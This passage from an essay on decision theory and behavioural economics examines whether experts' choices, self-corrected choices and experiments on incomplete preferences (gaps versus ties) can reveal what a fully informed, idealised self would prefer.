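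Bronnenberg and colleagues have to assume that a brand is really worth the same to experts and non-experts in order to treat pharmacists' purchases as what everyone would buy if informed. That is plausible for aspirin, because most people want the same thing from it, but less so for food. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average shopper. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef raised the likelihood of buying the store brand in 148 and lowered it in 93, and it reduced purchases of national brands by only 2% on average. So for most foods, either shoppers have little to learn or the experts disagree.

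Even with aspirin, telling a patient the facts could make her worse off if Bayer relieves her headache better because she believes in it, as Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge. A pharmacist's own shopping shows what an informed person chooses for herself. Railton's version of the idealised self depends instead on what the pharmacist would want to buy if she were in the position of someone who believed in the brand. She might then want Bayer, but her shopping records wouldn't show that.

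Experts' choices are a poor guide for people with different aims. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) point out in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that we can't use experienced investors' choices to find out how someone else should invest for retirement if that person wants to take a different amount of risk. Ines has the same problem if she asks a doctor whether to study medicine. The doctor knows far more about the work than she does, but also chose it and has had years to come to care about it.

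### Do people correct their own choices?

Another approach is to ask people themselves whether they want their choices to follow certain rules. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. One rule was a version of alpha, which requires that an option chosen from a menu still be chosen when other options are removed. Subjects who accepted a rule agreed to let it determine one of their choices, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule and only about 10% accepted its opposite, so they weren't simply agreeing to whatever the experimenters proposed.

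The subjects then chose between lotteries that earlier experiments had found likely to produce violations. For example, a subject might face these three:

- Black: a 20% chance of $10
- Grey: a 40% chance of $6
- White: a 20% chance of $7

Suppose a participant chooses black when all three options are available but grey when only black and grey are. Her choices violate alpha, the rule that an option chosen from a larger set must also be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. The experimenters showed participants in this position the rule and their choices side by side, and let them change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

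Subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of 468 violations, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. The remaining changes did not fit neatly into either group. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the subjects' own standards. Subjects may have left some conflicts in place because they were tired. In a version that charged subjects $1 to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts in place at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

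The average hides large differences between the rules:

| Rule | Violations | Subject changed lottery choices to fit the rule | Same figure for the opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 63 | 78% | 14% of 42 |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 0% of 22 |
| Choosing the same way every time | 52 | 79% | 43% of 7 |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 24% of 29 |
| Stochastic dominance | 194 | 29% | 44% of 16 |
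| Branch independence (replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change the choice) | 22 | 55% | 25% of 8 |

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. Alpha and transitivity were the only rules whose violations subjects were reliably more willing to correct than violations of the opposite rule. They then repeated the alpha part of the experiment online with 451 people and confirmed the result, with smaller effects.

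There is too little evidence to conclude much about two of the other rules, because only seven violations of the opposite of "choose the same way every time" and eight of the opposite of branch independence were available for comparison. The evidence about independence is better. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online experiment with 500 people, who changed their lottery choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and in the same share of conflicts with its opposite. Bayle and colleagues cite other experiments in which people kept violating independence after hearing the arguments for it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both kinds of experiment as involving "some sort of 'education' or 'preaching'", but this often fails to change people's choices.

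Independence may be hard to understand. Benjamin and colleagues split it into six simpler rules, each meant to be obvious once stated. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, then showed them pairs of their choices that conflicted with a rule and asked whether it made sense for the two choices to differ. One rule was that it shouldn't matter whether a gamble has one stage or two if the overall chances are the same. Of the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, 26.1% had initially broken this rule.

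Across the six rules, the returning students' choices were inconsistent in 22.4% of possible cases at first and 8.4% by the end. Choosing at random would give 50%. Cycles in their rankings fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The students changed their minds in 46.0% of conflicts, but in only 1.9% of the cases where the experimenters showed them a pair of choices that already agreed, so they weren't changing answers merely because someone asked again. But only the students with conflicting choices saw a message pointing out the conflict, and some may have taken it as a hint to change their answers.

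Participants kept breaking one of the six rules just as often. Under this rule, a choice should not depend on what could have happened earlier but didn't. For example, someone choosing between a safe and a risky investment at 50 should choose the same way whether or not she sees how else her earlier investments might have turned out. Benjamin and colleagues connect these violations with regret. If that is right, some people reject independence because they care about something it requires them to ignore, and explaining the rule more clearly won't change that.

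### Do revised choices converge?

Benjamin and colleagues present their method as a way to get closer to the choices a person would make after full deliberation and without error, citing Railton for the idea. The revised choices become more consistent. But if informed choices are to define a person's values, it also matters whether she would reach the same choices however she reconsidered.

Consistency doesn't guarantee this. The subject who chose black from the three lotteries and grey from the two can satisfy alpha by choosing black both times or grey both times, but one choice suggests that she prefers the larger prize and the other that she prefers the better chance of winning. Similarly, Ines's two idealised selves each had a consistent ranking, but they disagreed about law and music because they had learned the facts in different orders.

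A direct test would take the same person through two different routes and compare the results. The students' second session came close, since it presented the questions in a new order. But most students saw different sums of money the second time, and all had already done the exercise once. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in the group's willingness to take risks, though individual students could have changed in opposite directions.

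It is also unclear whether people were discovering preferences they already had or forming new ones. When students in the later version of the retirement experiment changed a choice, they could explain that they had made a mistake at first, or that "answering all of these questions made me change what I want". Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as endorsing the rule. That is reasonable for testing whether people accept the rule, but the second answer describes a new preference.

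Gaps make this problem worse. Suppose a subject has a gap between black and grey and takes black on one occasion and grey on another. An experimenter who assumes the subject's preferences are complete will record a conflict and, if the subject then makes the two choices match, a corrected mistake. But the subject may have had no preference to get wrong, and the experimenter may only have prompted her to fill the gap. Neither experiment tests completeness. Nielsen and Rehbeck don't include it among their rules, and Benjamin and colleagues explicitly assume it.

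### Three ways to look for a gap

Most experiments require subjects to choose something from every menu, which can hide gaps in their preferences from the experimenter. A subject who can't rank two options might always take the one on the left, or the one that is cheaper to produce, and her choices may then look like those of someone with a complete ranking. If she picks at random instead, she looks careless rather than unable to rank the options.

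One remedy is to test small improvements to each option in turn. Suppose Ines chooses between law with an extra £100 and music, and later between law and music with an extra £100:

| Her preferences | If law has the extra £100 | If music has the extra £100 |
|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | Law | Music |
| She clearly prefers law | Law | Law |
| She clearly prefers music | Music | Music |
| She has a gap | Either | Either |

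The only sign of a gap in Ines's ranking is that she takes the career without the £100 both times. If she has a gap and picks at random, she will do this only a quarter of the time, so an experimenter who tests her once will probably miss the gap. Someone with a complete ranking can also show this pattern by mistake. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the test many times, and Ines may adopt a rule for answering along the way.

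Another method is to let people pay a small fee to put off the decision. Someone who is indifferent between law and music has no reason to pay, because she can take either one and keep the money. *Choice, Deferral and Consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which people chose from menus of real goods. Some had to choose every time, while others could pay a little to defer. When those who could defer did choose, their choices were generally more consistent than those of the people who had to choose. We would expect this if people choose erratically when forced to decide between options their preferences don't rank. But people with complete rankings could also produce this result if they defer when two options are close in value, since that is when they are most likely to make mistakes.

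The remaining method is to let people pay for a coin toss to decide, or to offer them the toss when indifference can't explain why they take it. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) did the second in *Revealed Preferences under Uncertainty*. Their subjects could choose a bet with known odds, choose a bet with unknown odds, or leave the choice to chance. As the known odds improve, someone with a complete ranking should switch from the unknown odds to the known ones, and can be indifferent at no more than one point. Many subjects left the choice to chance at several points. Gaps in their rankings would explain that, but so would a liking for randomising, perhaps as a hedge against the unknown odds.

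Deferral and randomising share a weakness when used as tests for gaps in a person's preferences. A gap makes it permissible for Ines to pay to avoid choosing, but gives her no reason to do so. Her reason must be something else, such as disliking the decision, fearing blame or hoping to learn more, and a person with a complete ranking can have the same reasons.

### Ties or gaps?

A simpler way to find out which options people would accept is to let them choose more than one. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) offered 138 people at the University of St Andrews 50 menus of two, three or four items. Each item was a pair of £10 gift cards for local shops, cafés and restaurants, and subjects could choose as many items as they liked.

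At the end, the experimenter drew one menu at random. A subject who had ticked everything on it received a random item and £2.40. Anyone else picked a single item, and received £2.40 if she had ticked it before and £1.20 if not. Ticking everything was therefore risky for a subject unless she didn't mind which item she got.

Gerasimou then looked for the complete ranking, with ties allowed, that best fitted each subject's choices. Only five of the 138 subjects fitted one perfectly. For 100 subjects, a ranking fitted the remaining choices after 15 or fewer of the 50 were dropped, whereas simulated subjects who chose at random needed at least 25 dropped. For 83 of those 100 subjects, the best-fitting ranking contained at least one tie. An experimenter who allowed only one answer per menu would have recorded strict preferences that these 83 people may not have had.

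The method distinguishes ties from strict preferences, but not from gaps. Suppose Ines ticks every option she would be willing to take. From better-paid law, worse-paid law and music, she ticks better-paid law and music. Between music and either law offer, she ticks both, and between the two law offers she ticks only the better-paid one. All her answers except the one comparing music with worse-paid law fit a ranking in which music ties with better-paid law and worse-paid law comes last. The method would therefore record the gaps between music and the two law offers as one tie and one mistake. The third-option test that Eliaz and Ok's theory supports would reveal this error from her full set of answers, but Gerasimou tests only for complete rankings.

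The results also suggest that subjects sometimes ticked more than one item when the items were not tied. On menus of two, subjects ticked both items 16.2% of the time. A menu of three contains three pairs, so if 16.2% of pairs were tied, at most 48.7% of the menus of three could contain a tie. The share with a tie for first place would be lower, since some ties would be between the two less preferred items. But subjects ticked more than one item on 53.8% of the menus of three.

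A likely explanation is that the two kinds of menu had different consequences. Ticking both items on a menu of two left the outcome to chance, while ticking two out of three kept both available until the end without penalty. Some subjects may have ticked a second item to put off deciding, perhaps because they had gaps in their preferences or wanted more time.

### Reversals and longer cycles

Economists can also look for incomplete preferences in choices that people had to make. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, analysed an experiment in which 154 people each divided a budget among three accounts 50 times, at varying prices. Only one account would pay out. One account had a one-in-three chance of paying out, and the other two shared the remaining two-thirds chance in unknown proportions.

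The analysis relies on the weak axiom. The shopper who bought different baskets of bread and milk on Monday and Tuesday violated it, because both baskets were affordable on both days. On Tuesday, the shopper could have bought Monday's basket with £2 to spare. Someone indifferent between the baskets would have done that and spent the £2 on more food. So this kind of reversal works like a small-improvement test in which the improvement comes from the prices.

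Choices that satisfy the weak axiom can still form longer cycles when there are three accounts, though not when there are only two goods. Dembo and colleagues treat reversals between two options as failures of completeness, because someone who always picks the best option on a complete ranking would never produce them. They treat longer cycles without such reversals as failures of transitivity.

Of the 154 subjects, 134 had at least one reversal, and the median subject had four. Only 25 had longer cycles that contained no reversal, and all 25 also had reversals elsewhere. But the inconsistencies were small. Treating the median subject as having 3.6% less to spend in each round was enough to remove all of them from her choices. In a matching experiment, another 168 people knew that each account had a one-in-three chance, and their median was also four reversals, so the unknown odds don't seem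 to have caused the reversals.

I doubt these results show that 134 people had incomplete preferences. A reversal shows that the subject did not always choose the best option on a fixed, complete ranking. She may have had no such ranking, or she may have had one but misjudged a price, lost concentration or changed her mind between rounds. The departures were small, which fits all these explanations, since mistakes and small gaps in a ranking both matter most when options are close. The 20 people with no reversals may also have had gaps in their rankings that they filled the same way every time.

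Letting subjects reconsider might help to distinguish mistakes from incomplete preferences. Someone who had made a mistake would want to change one of the two choices, while someone with incomplete preferences could look at both and find nothing to correct. But if people revise choices just to look consistent, this test would miss some incomplete preferences too.

### Why no experiment reaches full information

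Subjects in the revision experiments knew the prizes and probabilities from the start. They learned how their choices fitted together, but almost no new facts about their options. The experiments therefore tested the effect of better reasoning, which is only part of what the idealised self is supposed to have.

These experiments also wouldn't work if subjects had full information. A subject who knew how Nielsen and Rehbeck's dice would land would no longer face a gamble, and neither does the idealised Ines, who knows which ball will come out of the urn.

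Choosing an aspirin is closer to the fully informed choice the proposal requires, because a few facts about ingredients and safety may be nearly all that matters. When the choice is between careers, an experimenter can tell Ines what lawyers earn and let her spend a week in a law firm, but can't give her a whole career as a lawyer, let alone several careers to compare.

This makes it hard for an experiment to show whether full information would close a gap in someone's preferences. If Ines still can't decide after learning a hundred facts, someone can always say that one more would settle it. If she does decide, that shows at most that one gap closed, and she may have chosen only because she was tired of being asked.

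A more modest experiment could give groups different amounts of information about the same options and let everyone pay a small fee to avoid choosing. If fewer people paid in better-informed groups, and almost nobody paid in the best-informed one, that would suggest that most such gaps in preference come from ignorance. If the share of people paying stopped falling while many still paid, that would be some evidence that more facts would not help. None of the studies above varied both what people knew and whether they had to choose.
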